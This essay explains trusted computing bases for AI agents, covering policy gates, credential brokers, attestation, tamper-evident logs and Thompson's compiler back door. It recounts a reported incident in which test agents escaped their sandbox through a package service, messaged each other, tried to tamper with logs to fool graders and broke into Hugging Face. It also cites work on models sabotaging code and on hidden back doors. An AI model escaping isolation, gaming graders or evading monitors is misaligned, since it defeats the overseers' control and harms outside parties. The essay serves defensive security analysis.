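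The same post argues that AI has made an oversized base riskier. It quotes the security specialist Dino Dai Zovi, who reasons that if AI makes flaws 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, unnecessary code becomes a correspondingly greater liability. The multiplier is an assumption, not a measurement. It is still plausible that the risk has grown, because organisations have often left unneeded privileges in place on the assumption that nobody would soon find a way to use them.

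### Keeping the language model outside

Some recent designs for agents treat the language model much as Anderson treated the malicious user. The model may output any request, and a separate mechanism determines which requests are granted. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue against leaving that decision to the model because it typically receives its owner's instructions and outsiders' documents in one stream of text, with no reliable marker of who wrote which part. Training can help a model distinguish them, but it can't guarantee that the model always will.

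Their design, called Trinity, lets the model propose an action by choosing from a fixed list of action types and filling in the details. A conventional program then computes a function

σ(action, parameters, context) → allow or deny.

The context includes the user's identity and the origin of the data. The model never calls tools itself; if the answer is "allow", another program, called an adapter, converts the proposal into a tool call.

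For the furniture buyer, one action might be "pay this amount to this account for this order". The function could return "allow" only if the order is open, the supplier file lists the account for that supplier, and the amount is no more than the unpaid part of the order. A forged invoice might lead the model to propose a fraudulent payment, but the function doesn't read the invoice and instead compares the proposal with the company's own records.

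Trinity adds two restrictions. It labels data by origin and sensitivity, for example as untrusted, internal or confidential, and blocks data from moving to a less sensitive label unless an explicit, recorded step releases it. It also divides the agent in two. The part that reads outside documents can't use privileged tools, and the part that can use them receives only labelled summaries or extracted fields.

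Bhattarai and Vu state a theorem that if σ is correctly implemented and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can cause a denied action. The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions, so the hard part is making those assumptions true. The trusted base includes the program that reads proposals, the policy engine, the labelling system, the log and all the adapters, so it grows whenever the company adds a tool. The paper suggests targets for testing such a system, including no forbidden actions and fewer than 5% of harmless actions blocked, but these are goals and not results.

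*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* is more pessimistic about agents because it counts the model as part of the trusted computing base. Suppose a model acts as the reference monitor and correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests. If each attempt were independent, someone who made 300 attempts would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer. The paper suggests correcting the model's decisions with reliable information from outside it, but says provable security is challenging and "perhaps impossible" to achieve on a probabilistic base.

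A design like Trinity escapes this objection if people write the rules in advance, but that is harder to do for a general-purpose assistant. *Systems Security Foundations* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. Ideally, the agent could open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else. No developer has written a rule for this request, so something must derive one from the user's English sentence. If a language model does this, a mistaken rule could let the agent do things the user never asked for. By the membership test, the model is then part of the trusted computing base again, even if a conventional program enforces the rule perfectly.

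The company's invoice agent does nearly the same task every day, so the finance department can write the rules once, and other people can review them before the agent handles any money.

Rules also need to apply to actions that have a recognisable meaning. Many browser agents work through clicks and keystrokes, and it is hard to write a rule about payees in terms of clicks. *Systems Security Foundations* describes ceLLMate, which applies rules to the messages the browser sends to websites, where the effect of the clicks is clearer. Two other systems, CaMeL and FIDES, make the agent write its plan as a program before carrying it out. Conventional analysis can then trace where the plan would send data, if its tools have well-defined meanings.

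For agents that find new tools while running, *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* calls for a privileged step that decides which permissions and checks apply to each new tool. This step also belongs in the trusted computing base. If it classified a tool that sends money as one that only reads data, every later check could work correctly and still allow a payment they should have blocked.

### Less code with the same privileges

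Developers can shrink an agent's core without shrinking its trusted computing base. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the language model to an untrusted user and the software that runs the agent to an operating-system kernel. The paper examines four open-source agents that run on users' own computers: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. In all four, the code that controlled access to files had the same privileges as the code that processed incoming material, so a serious fault in the processing code could undermine the access control.

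Nanobot's developers keep its code short. Pirch and colleagues accept that this may make the code easier to audit, but warn that it doesn't automatically separate privileges. Microkernels such as seL4 reduce the code in the core by moving functions out of it, and those functions lose the core's privileges.

Suppose the furniture buyer's payment program has 20,000 lines, of which 15,000 read invoices in different file formats. The developers move those 15,000 lines into a plug-in and say the core now has only 5,000. If the plug-in still runs in the same process, it can read the bank credential and change the rule engine's memory, so the trusted computing base for vetted accounts still contains all 20,000 lines.

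If the developers instead run the invoice reader as a separate program that can only return a supplier's name, an account number and an amount, the worst it can do is return false values. The rule engine will refuse an account that isn't in the supplier file. The trusted computing base for ensuring that payments go only to vetted accounts then shrinks to the 5,000 lines, plus whatever keeps the two programs apart.

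The separated reader can still cause other problems, such as reporting the wrong amount, which the rule engine would catch only if the amount exceeded the order. Separation has removed the reader from the trusted computing base for one property, and the company has to repeat the test for every other property it cares about.

### Permitted but foolish payments

The main objection to small, deterministic bases is that they protect only properties that are easy to state. A program can check that an account is in a file, but it can't check whether a payment is sensible, as in the case of the chairs that arrived with cracked frames.

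Saltzer and Schroeder observed that programs guarding a piece of data can enforce any access restriction that someone can write as an algorithm. The hard part is therefore defining "sensible." They also reported that researchers who tried to state even the well-documented rules for military secrets ended up with surprisingly complex models.

Bhattarai and Vu largely accept the objection. They distinguish authorisation security, which means preventing actions that the rules forbid, from overall safety, which also covers harm done through permitted actions. They claim to guarantee only authorisation security and describe their boundaries as one of the layers an agent needs. That layer may still be useful to a company that mainly fears paying a fraudster, since such a payment usually goes to an unfamiliar account. It is much less useful to a company that mostly loses money on bad purchases from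 real suppliers.

Some critics complain that a fixed list of actions is too restrictive. Bhattarai and Vu reply that every useful deployment restricts its agent somehow, and that designers can extend the list to cover any legitimate task. But a longer list only lets the agent do more, and doesn't help the policy engine distinguish a wise payment from a foolish one.

They take more seriously the criticism that nobody can design an adequate gate, because deciding whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe is related to problems that no algorithm can solve in general. They answer that the gate only has to enforce policies that people have written, and that those policies can be cautious, even if they sometimes block legitimate actions. This is a good answer for account numbers, since comparing a number with a list is easy. It doesn't help with the chairs, because nobody has written down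 a complete policy for them.

Designers can add a model that judges the quality of a purchase and have fixed rules act on its output. The *AOS* policy engine can also refuse an action when confidence falls below a set threshold, which helps if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong. If the model is highly confident in a wrong judgment about the chairs, the rules will still act on it.

Another option is to replace a judgement with a fact that someone records. The company could refuse to pay until the warehouse confirms that the goods arrived undamaged. The rule engine can check for that confirmation, so it would have withheld payment for the cracked chairs. This adds the warehouse worker to the trusted base, but the worker can see the chairs, which the agent can't. The approach works less well for questions such as whether the company needed 60 new chairs.

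When no record can settle the matter, the company can enforce a weaker property that limits its losses. Suppose the rule engine lets the agent spend at most €30,000 a week without a person's approval. Even an agent with terrible judgement could then waste no more than that in a week unless a person approved it. The engine only has to add up payments and compare the total with the limit, so the trusted computing base stays small. The company still has to decide how much it can afford to lose and set the limit accordingly.

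## Secrets, brokers, sandboxes and logs as links in a chain

The furniture buyer's agent never receives the bank credential, because the broker holds it. Suppose the broker keeps the credential in a vault, a service that stores secrets in encrypted form, and fetches it for each payment. The vault has to verify that the request comes from the broker, so the broker needs a credential of its own. Anyone who stole that second credential could use it to fetch the bank credential.

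### Secret zero

SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) follows a typical chain. (SPIFFE is a set of open standards for identifying software, and the title refers to an old joke in which the world rests on an endless stack of turtles.) A vault holds the password to a database, a token opens the vault, an automated build system delivers the token, and the build system logs in with a password. Engineers call this last credential, which no other secret protects, "secret zero".

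Secret zero tends to last for years, because replacing it is risky and people put it off. Anyone who copies it can use it, since the vault doesn't check who presents the credential. A person or an installation script also has to put it in place, which gives more people and programs a chance to leak it.

SPIFFE's alternative is to work out a program's identity from evidence about where and how it runs, so that nobody has to give it a password. In the invoice system, this would work as follows:

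1. The broker's machine contains a security chip, known as a Trusted Platform Module. The chip holds a private key that never leaves it.
2. An identity server encrypts a challenge that only this chip can decrypt. A correct answer tells the server which machine it is dealing with.
3. A helper program on the machine asks the operating system about the program that wants an identity, for example which user account it runs under.
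4. If the answers match an entry in the company's registration records, such as "the broker runs on this machine under this account", the server signs a certificate that expires soon afterwards.
5. The broker presents the certificate to the vault and receives the bank credential.

Giving a credential a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy. A stolen password that the company replaces once a year works for another six months on average, while a stolen certificate that lasts an hour works for about 30 minutes. But a thief who still controls the broker's machine can get a new certificate every hour, so the short lifetime mainly helps against people who get in once and then lose access.

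According to SPIFFE's *Solving the Bottom Turtle*, a book about the same standards, frequent renewal puts more load on the issuing servers and the network and makes programs less able to survive an outage. If certificates last an hour and the identity server is down for two, the broker can't open the vault and invoices go unpaid.

The certificate also limits what its holder can do. It names one program, so the vault can let the broker read only the bank credential. Kasselman lists a related advantage in *SPIFFE at the BotAuth BoF*: there are no permanent accounts in which privileges accumulate.

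None of this changes the bank credential. If the bank issues a key that is valid for two years, someone who copies it from the broker's memory may be able to use it until it expires, however short-lived the broker's own certificates are.

| Step | What the company gains | What it still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The broker holds the bank credential | The agent can't leak it | The broker's program and staff |
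| A vault stores it for the broker | There is one place to replace it and to record who fetched it | The vault and whatever opens it |
| A certificate opens the vault | A stolen copy soon expires and opens little else | The identity server and the registration records |
| A chip identifies the machine | Someone who copies the disk can't pose as the machine | The chip, and the operating system that identifies programs |
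| The manufacturer vouches for the chip | The company doesn't have to place a first secret on the machine | The manufacturer's design, factory and signing key |

The company can avoid relying on the manufacturer's signature by recording each chip's public key when the machine arrives. It then relies on the employee who records the keys, and it still relies on the manufacturer to have built a chip that keeps its private key secret.

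This is still better than ending the chain with a password in a file, because anyone who can read the file can use the password. To get the bank credential, an insider at the chip maker would need a copy of that chip's key and a way into the furniture buyer's network. The chip maker also takes no part in issuing certificates from day to day.

The new arrangement still has secrets that can leak, although SPIFFE claims otherwise. The identity server holds the keys that sign certificates, which is why SPIFFE's own book calls it a critical security component. A thief with a signing key could issue certificates in the broker's name until the company replaced the key. The registration records aren't secret, but anyone who can edit them can register another program as the broker. The company no longer has to keep a password secret, but it does have to keep these records correct, as it already does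 with the supplier file.

The machines also need to verify that they are connected to the genuine identity server. Usually someone carefully copies a file containing the server's public keys to each machine, which SPIFFE points out is an odd way to start such a system. In its proposed design, the servers also have security chips and identify themselves the same way the other machines do.

That design uses two independent identity servers, and every program accepts certificates from either. If one fails, the other carries on while it is rebuilt. The second server makes the system more reliable but the bank credential slightly less safe. If each server is down 1% of the time and failures are independent, both will be down only 0.01% of the time. But if each also has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1.99%, and one compromised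 server is enough to issue a false certificate.

### A broker that keeps the secret and misuses it

Even if every link in the chain holds and nobody steals the bank credential, the broker can still send money to the wrong person if someone asks it to.

Norm Hardy described the general problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using the example of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, which held its usage statistics and also the billing file. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing data.

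Nobody had stolen the compiler's permission. The compiler was acting for both the computer's owners and the user, and it could not determine whose authority to use for each file. Hardy called a program in this position a confused deputy.

A broker can easily end up in the same position. If its bank credential lets it pay anyone and it sends whatever payment the agent requests, the agent can also pay anyone, without ever seeing the credential. The broker still provides some protection, since the agent can't take the credential elsewhere and the company can cut the agent off without replacing it. But the company mainly cares about what the agent can cause, and hiding the credential doesn't by itself limit which payments the agent can make.

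Hardy's solution was to send permission with the request. The user would give the compiler a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would use that token to write the debugging output, instead of using its own broader permission. A user with no right to change the billing file would have no token for that file to give the compiler.

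The furniture buyer's broker does something similar if it sends only payments whose exact payee, account and amount the rule engine has signed. The agent's request alone then can't authorize a payment. Muruaga's single-use approvals follow the same principle. The broker also needs the right key to check the engine's signature.

The company could also ask its bank for a weaker credential, such as one that can pay only accounts registered with the bank in advance. A confused broker could then do less damage, but somebody would also have to keep the bank's list of accounts correct.

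Sandboxes have a similar weakness. A sandbox may block every direct connection to the internet and still let code inside it reach a service that has internet access. The isolation then depends on what that service will do for the code.

### What remote attestation proves

Remote attestation lets a machine give someone elsewhere evidence of which software it is running. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each program before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the program changes. Protected hardware stores the hashes. The verifier, the person or program requesting the evidence, sends a random number, and the hardware signs that number together with the hashes. The verifier checks the signature, uses the random number to confirm that the report is new, and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

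*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* applies this to agents that run on rented machines. An agent's behaviour depends on its code, its model, its tools and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise the model). These parts often come from different companies. The paper's system, Omega, combines the parts' hashes into a single identity, so a customer can check which program, model and adapter are in use.

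Omega runs on processors and graphics chips that protect the contents of their memory from the cloud company. This takes the cloud company's staff, operating system and drivers out of the trusted computing base for keeping the agent's data secret and unaltered. That base still includes the AMD and Nvidia hardware and Omega's own runtime software. The design doesn't defend against the cloud company switching the machine off, physical attacks, or attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

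Starting a separate protected virtual machine for one agent took about 18 seconds in the paper's tests, and measuring everything again for each action would add more delay. Omega therefore puts many agents in one protected machine. It also reuses its measurements of the parts that aren't expected to change, such as the hardware and runtime, and measures only the rest. Reusing measurements is sound only as long as those parts stay the same.

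Attestation identifies software but doesn't show whether it works correctly. The Omega paper assumes that a component behaves as expected once the system has validated its hash, and doesn't try to protect against a later compromise. If the furniture buyer's rule engine has always skipped the account check for invoices in Danish kroner, attestation will confirm only that this rule engine is running. Similarly, the hash of a language model's weights identifies the model but doesn't show whether it would notice a forged invoice.

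Checking only a machine's identity shows even less. SPIFFE notes that its chip-based check proves "which machine, not how healthy". The broker's computer would pass that check even if it were running altered software, which measuring the software is meant to detect.

Attestation can connect evidence gathered earlier to the system running now. If the company has tested a monitor model on 300 planted invoices, attestation can show that the model in use is the one it tested and not a cheaper substitute.

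The verifier also needs a list of acceptable hashes. The list usually has to come from the software's developer or someone who has examined the software, and it changes with every update. Whoever can add a hash to the list can authorise new software. This method is harder to apply to data that changes daily. For example, the rule engine's hash stays the same even if a clerk mistyped an account number in the supplier file that morning.

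### Logs that reveal tampering

If something goes wrong anyway, the company needs a log that nobody has secretly rewritten. *Right to History* uses a hash tree, or Merkle tree, for this. The system hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains.

Suppose an entry records a payment of €18,000 and someone later changes it to €8,000. The entry's hash changes, and so does every hash above it, up to the root. Anyone who kept the old root can tell that the log has changed. To prove that a particular entry is in the log, the system need only supply the neighbouring hash at each level. For 10,000 entries that means 14 hashes of 32 bytes, or 448 bytes, the figure the paper reports. Doubling the number of entries adds only one more hash. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's, with new entries added at the end.

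The tree doesn't protect against someone who controls the whole machine, and *Right to History* excludes this case from its guarantees. Such a person can stop the recording program, change the stored entries and build a new tree with a new root. The new log would look consistent, and only someone outside with a copy of an earlier root could show that it was false.

The company can therefore send the root to its auditor and its bank every evening. This takes almost no effort, and a forger would then have to alter or suppress every recipient's copy. Until the next root goes out, an intruder can still change entries made since the previous evening.

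A dishonest log-keeper could also maintain two histories and show one to the auditor and the other to the owner. Each history would be consistent with the roots its reader received, so the auditor and owner would discover the deception only by comparing their roots.

Certificate Transparency, which *Right to History* takes as its model, uses public logs to solve a similar problem on the web. When you visit your bank's website, your browser relies on a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the site's key. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can issue a certificate for the bank's site to somebody else. The bank can search the public logs for certificates it never requested, and anyone can check whether the log-keepers have changed old entries.

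This relies on detection by many readers instead of trust in one record-keeper. It doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and it helps only if someone looks and knows what to look for. Usually only the bank can tell whether it requested a new certificate that appears under its name.

Fewer people have an incentive to check an agent's log, since a fraudster who has received €18,000 has no reason to report the payment. The company also can't publish its suppliers and prices. It could publish only the log's roots, which would let outsiders detect a rewritten log but not a bad payment. The company's own staff and auditors, or software that reads the log for them, would still have to find bad payments.

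A log's reliability also depends on who writes its entries. In *Right to History*, the trusted core program writes them, but it records only actions that pass through it, and it takes some details from whoever submitted the action. For example, when an agent runs a program, the entry repeats a hash and an output size that the agent supplied, and the log preserves them unchanged even if they are false.

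For payments, the company can do better by having the broker record what it sent and comparing that record with the bank's statement, because the agent cannot write to the bank's records.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills, and looking for its solutions. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

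OpenAI had not given the agents' sandboxes direct internet access. But some tasks required extra software packages, so the agents could use a package service that OpenAI hosted. The service had internet access so that it could download packages. Keeping the agents offline therefore depended on the service doing nothing else for them. By the membership test, it belonged to the trusted computing base for isolation, even though it was only meant to deliver software.

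The package service's software contained faults that OpenAI didn't know about, and the service ended up sending requests to the internet for the agents. It was a confused deputy, and its internet access corresponded to the compiler's permission to write to the billing file. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated", and it later wrote that it had tested and validated the sandbox. Those tests had not revealed how much the isolation depended on the package service.

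Many of the sandboxes also used the same credential for the service. OpenAI says in its technical report that this credential already let agents leave messages for one another there. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could share what they had found. Giving each sandbox its own credential with narrower permissions might have prevented this, or at least made it easier to see which agent was doing what.

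OpenAI's two August accounts give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages through the package service, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The package service fails. Responders find that someone has gained administrator control of it and take it offline |
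| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own investigation with the intrusion at Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

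The alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents came eleven days after they returned to the internet and six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its main training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had deployed by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

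This estimate is probably somewhat generous. OpenAI says it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved. A monitor built beforehand might have missed more.

An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders correctly traced an alert to the evaluation and let the evaluation continue. The estimate is therefore better evidence that a warning would have arrived in time than that it would have prevented the breach.

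OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. These rules make the company less reliant on a tired engineer correctly interpreting an unfamiliar signal at night. Hugging Face changed its alerting too. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

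People disagree about why the earlier signals had so little effect. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message system or understand its significance. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

A later New York Times report makes OpenAI's explanation look incomplete. According to the reprint in The Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees raised concerns with top executives months before the incident. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Business Standard (2026), which carried the same report, says the employees' emails warned of inadequate monitoring during tests.

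If the report is right, at least part of the problem was a decision rather than a misunderstanding. Better alerts can help when a warning never reaches the right person or that person doesn't understand it, but they help much less when the person understands it and judges that acting on it isn't worth the delay.

The logs held up better. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an outside inquiry, reports that agents tried to tamper with them. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. Most of those attempts were aimed at fooling the automated graders. The company therefore still had those records when it reconstructed what had happened.

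The security tool that raised the alert on 19 July was in a weaker position because some of its credentials were in the same secrets service as those of the systems it watched. Agents read that service's contents less than three hours after the alert. Those credentials might let someone interfere with the tool, so an earlier theft could have put the alert at risk. Keeping the tool's credentials in a separate vault would remove its dependence on the shared service, although the second vault would need its own way to recognise the tool.

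## When the tools of inspection come from what they inspect

An inspection tool can depend on the systems it watches by sharing a secrets service with them. The dependence is more basic if those systems helped make the tool. Programmers encountered this problem with compilers long before anyone used AI models to test AI models.

### Thompson's compiler

People write programs as source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler then translates the source into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a processor can run but hardly anybody reads. Someone who wants to know whether a program is safe normally reads the source and assumes that the binary does the same thing.

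*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the Turing Award lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson, showed how that assumption can fail. The lecture starts from the fact that compilers usually compile themselves. The C compiler is written in C, so the existing compiler translates the source code of the next one.

Thompson used a harmless example to show that information can survive in the binary after it has been removed from the source. Programmers write some characters as codes, such as \v for a vertical tab. To add this code to the compiler, a programmer writes in the source that \v means character number 11, and compiles it. The resulting compiler can handle \v, so the programmer can change the source so that it, in effect, defines \v as \v. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but each new compiler built with the previous one still contains it.

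Malicious code can persist in the same way. Thompson added two pieces of code to the compiler. One recognised the Unix login program and made it accept an extra password that Thompson knew. The other recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces into the new compiler. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete both pieces from the source. The compiler would still add the password to the login program and both pieces to each new compiler, even though the source code for both programs was clean.

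The furniture buyer's reviewers could likewise read all 300 lines of the rule engine, correctly conclude that it refuses unknown accounts, and then run a binary that lets one through. Recompiling the engine, or even the compiler, wouldn't help.

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson tried the corrupt compiler on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed. The demonstration also affected the disassembler, which was built with the same compiler. A disassembler displays a binary's instructions in readable form, so it was the obvious tool for finding the hidden code.

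Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Hardly anyone can follow this advice literally, since even a programmer who writes every line needs a compiler. Thompson added that the same attack could be carried out in a processor's built-in microcode. The lecture's subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software, in which case the chain of checks would end with people.

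### A second compiler as a check

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a way to detect such a compiler, building on an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in a few sentences in 1998. It needs a second compiler of different origin. Suppose a company doubts compiler A, has what is supposedly A's source, and also has an unrelated compiler T. In the simplest case, where A was compiled from its own source by an identical copy of itself, the company does the following:

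1. It compiles A's source with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, the company probably has the wrong source or settings. A corrupt compiler can pass this step too.
2. It compiles A's source with T. This produces a new compiler, B. Its instructions differ from A's, because T translates in its own way, but B should behave as A's source prescribes.
3. It compiles A's source with B, which produces C.
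4. It compares C with A, bit for bit.

If A matches its source code, A and B are two translations of the same text. They should therefore give the same output for the same input, just as two differently compiled programs that calculate 2 + 2 should both print 4. Compiling A's source with either one should produce the same file. If A contains hidden code, C will lack it and differ from A, unless T inserted exactly the same code.

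Wheeler proved that if C and A are identical and certain assumptions hold, A's binary corresponds to A's source. The proof does not show that the source is harmless. If a programmer openly wrote a back door into the source, the binary would contain it and C and A would still match. But anyone who read the source could find the back door, which Thompson's method had made impossible.

The assumptions are fairly demanding:

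- T, and the computers that run the test, must contain nothing that alters these particular compilations. T may be slow, or even malicious in other ways.
- T must interpret the programming language as A's source requires.
- The compiler that A's source describes must be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output.
- The comparison must be honest, and the file tested must be the one that the company actually runs.

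Wheeler calls T "trusted" because there is justified confidence in it, which makes it trustworthy in the older vocabulary of computer security.

A mismatch shows that at least one assumption is false, but not that anyone attacked the compiler. Wheeler's test of tcc, a small C compiler, exposed an ordinary defect in how tcc handled some numbers. The method also worked on GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry, and detected a Lisp compiler that researchers had deliberately corrupted.

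The company could instead use T for everything, but Wheeler objects that this only moves the problem, since the company would then have to protect T perfectly. Using T to check A makes an attack much harder, because the attacker must corrupt both compilers in the same way, probably without knowing which compiler the company will choose as T. The company can choose T later, keep the choice secret, or repeat the test with several compilers. Two unrelated compilers may well share an ordinary mistake, but they are very unlikely to share, by accident, code that recognises a login program and reproduces itself.

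### Reproducible builds and a 357-byte seed

A simpler and more common problem is that somebody replaces a binary after an uncompromised compiler has produced it. In an annotation to Thompson's lecture, Wheeler recommends reproducible builds for this case. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets an identical file. Programmers have to remove accidental differences, such as the compilation time that many tools write into the file. Several organisations can then build the program separately and compare hashes. If an intruder alters the file on one organisation's server, its hash will differ from the others and reveal the change.

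If everyone who compiles a program uses the same corrupt compiler, they will all get the same corrupt file. Developers can deal with this by starting the chain of builds with less ready-made binary code. GNU Guix is a system that builds software packages from published recipes. In 2023 its developers announced that more than 22,000 packages were built up from a 357-byte program.

That program converts pairs of typed digits into bytes, and someone with a processor manual can check it by hand. The developers use it to build a slightly more capable program, then an assembler, a simple C compiler, an old version of GCC, and eventually a modern one. People can read the source at every step. This applies the old principle of keeping the trusted computing base small to the programs used to build software, instead of to the code that is running.

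Besides the 357 bytes, the builds rely on a processor, an operating-system kernel and a ready-made program of about 25 megabytes that runs the build scripts. If one of these tampered with the files, reading the 357 bytes would not reveal it.

### xz and trust in authors

Linux systems commonly include xz, a set of compression tools. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found a back door in its two latest releases after noticing that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. On some versions of Linux, the login service loaded a library that loaded xz's compression library, so the security of remote logins depended on a project that one volunteer had maintained mostly alone.

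A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years sending the project useful changes, gained the right to publish releases, and then put the back door into the released files. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

Wheeler's test would not have found this back door, because the compiler had not been tampered with. A reproducible build would have confirmed that everyone who started from the released files got the same program, including the back door. Comparing those files with the project's public repository would have shown a difference, but release files often differ from the repository for innocent reasons, so someone would still have had to examine the difference.

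A careful reader could have found the back door, but the project's users relied on its maintainers to do the reading. Freund found it through the program's behavior, after noticing that logins were slow. Nobody had asked him to check xz, and without that slowdown the back door might have stayed there much longer.

### When models build and grade models

Thompson's compiler was dangerous because it produced both the login program and its own successor. AI models increasingly have a similar role. Anthropic has said that Claude writes a large majority of the code the company adds to its software. Developers also use models to grade answers during training and to evaluate new models.

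The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a model used for inspection. For a time, a faulty setting switched off both the blocking and the recording of dangerous biological content in contractors' chats. To find out what it had missed, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent in that period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The reliability of that figure depends largely on what Sonnet 5 can recognise.

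Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that engineers, under time pressure, used the model to debug the software that evaluated it. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model, one that doesn't behave as its developers intend, "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique that quotes this passage, praises Anthropic for disclosing the circularity but argues that the company hasn't resolved it.

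Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model offers a partial answer. It argues that Opus 4.6 cannot undermine its alignment assessment (the tests of whether it behaves as intended), partly because the model is unreliable on complex tasks. That may be a good reason to rely on tools this model helped build, but it becomes weaker as models become more capable.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers more recent models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that the report considers two ways a current model could help a future misaligned one, by planting back doors in code and by poisoning training data. Much of the report's reassurance depends on the claim that current models lack the strong covert capabilities needed to evade oversight without leaving evidence. If that is right, finding no evidence of sabotage is a good reason to think that little or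 none has happened.

thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog commentary on the document, accepts that the claim is probably true for now. But it points out that Anthropic's monitoring missed something that wasn't even covert. In one evaluation, a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review old records. thezvi also mentions that the risk report contains a review by Claude. The review does criticise one of Anthropic's arguments, that training has not simply taught models to do well on the alignment tests. That criticism can be useful whatever one thinks of Claude, because people can check it. Claude's approval of other parts of the report would be worth less to a reader who doubts the model.

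Experiments give some reason to take the worry seriously. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which leading models sabotaged code and mislabelled material. These cases show that models can behave this way, but not how often they do so in a developer's own training and testing.

### Where the comparison with compilers breaks down

Wheeler's test makes it worthwhile to read the source, but a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, have no readable source. The nearest equivalent is the training data, the training program and its settings. Even if a developer could prove that the weights came from particular data, nobody could read that data and work out how the model would treat a forged invoice. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* argues that anyone who can change the weights could add a back door that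 people can't currently find by examining them. It cites Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), who proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the trainer of a classifier can hide a back door that no feasible amount of testing will reveal.

Training is also rarely reproducible bit for bit. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. If a computer kept only three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 would come to 1,000, because each 4 would be rounded away, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) would come to 1,010. When thousands of chips work together, the order can vary from run to run, and small differences grow as training continues. Two runs can therefore produce different weights even if no one tampered with either. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows training, and repeating a large training run to check it would be extremely expensive.

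A second model is also less independent than a second compiler. Models from different companies are trained on many of the same web pages, some of which earlier models wrote, and a developer may train one model on another's answers. Someone who wants to influence several models can publish text that all of them will be trained on. Researchers have measured how similar these models' mistakes are, but such measurements don't settle a further difference from compilers. Wheeler could argue that two compilers won't acquire the same self-reproducing code by accident, whereas two models might well acquire the same bias that way, such as a tendency to excuse other AI agents, because similar training rewarded it in both.

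AI models differ from Thompson's compiler in some reassuring ways. The compiler copied its hidden code exactly, whereas a trait that one model passes to another through data may weaken or disappear. Much of what models produce for their successors is also ordinary source code, which people can read, test and compile with other tools. If the furniture buyer's agent wrote the monitor's test program, the company could still have someone else read it.

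### What a counterpart of Wheeler's test would need

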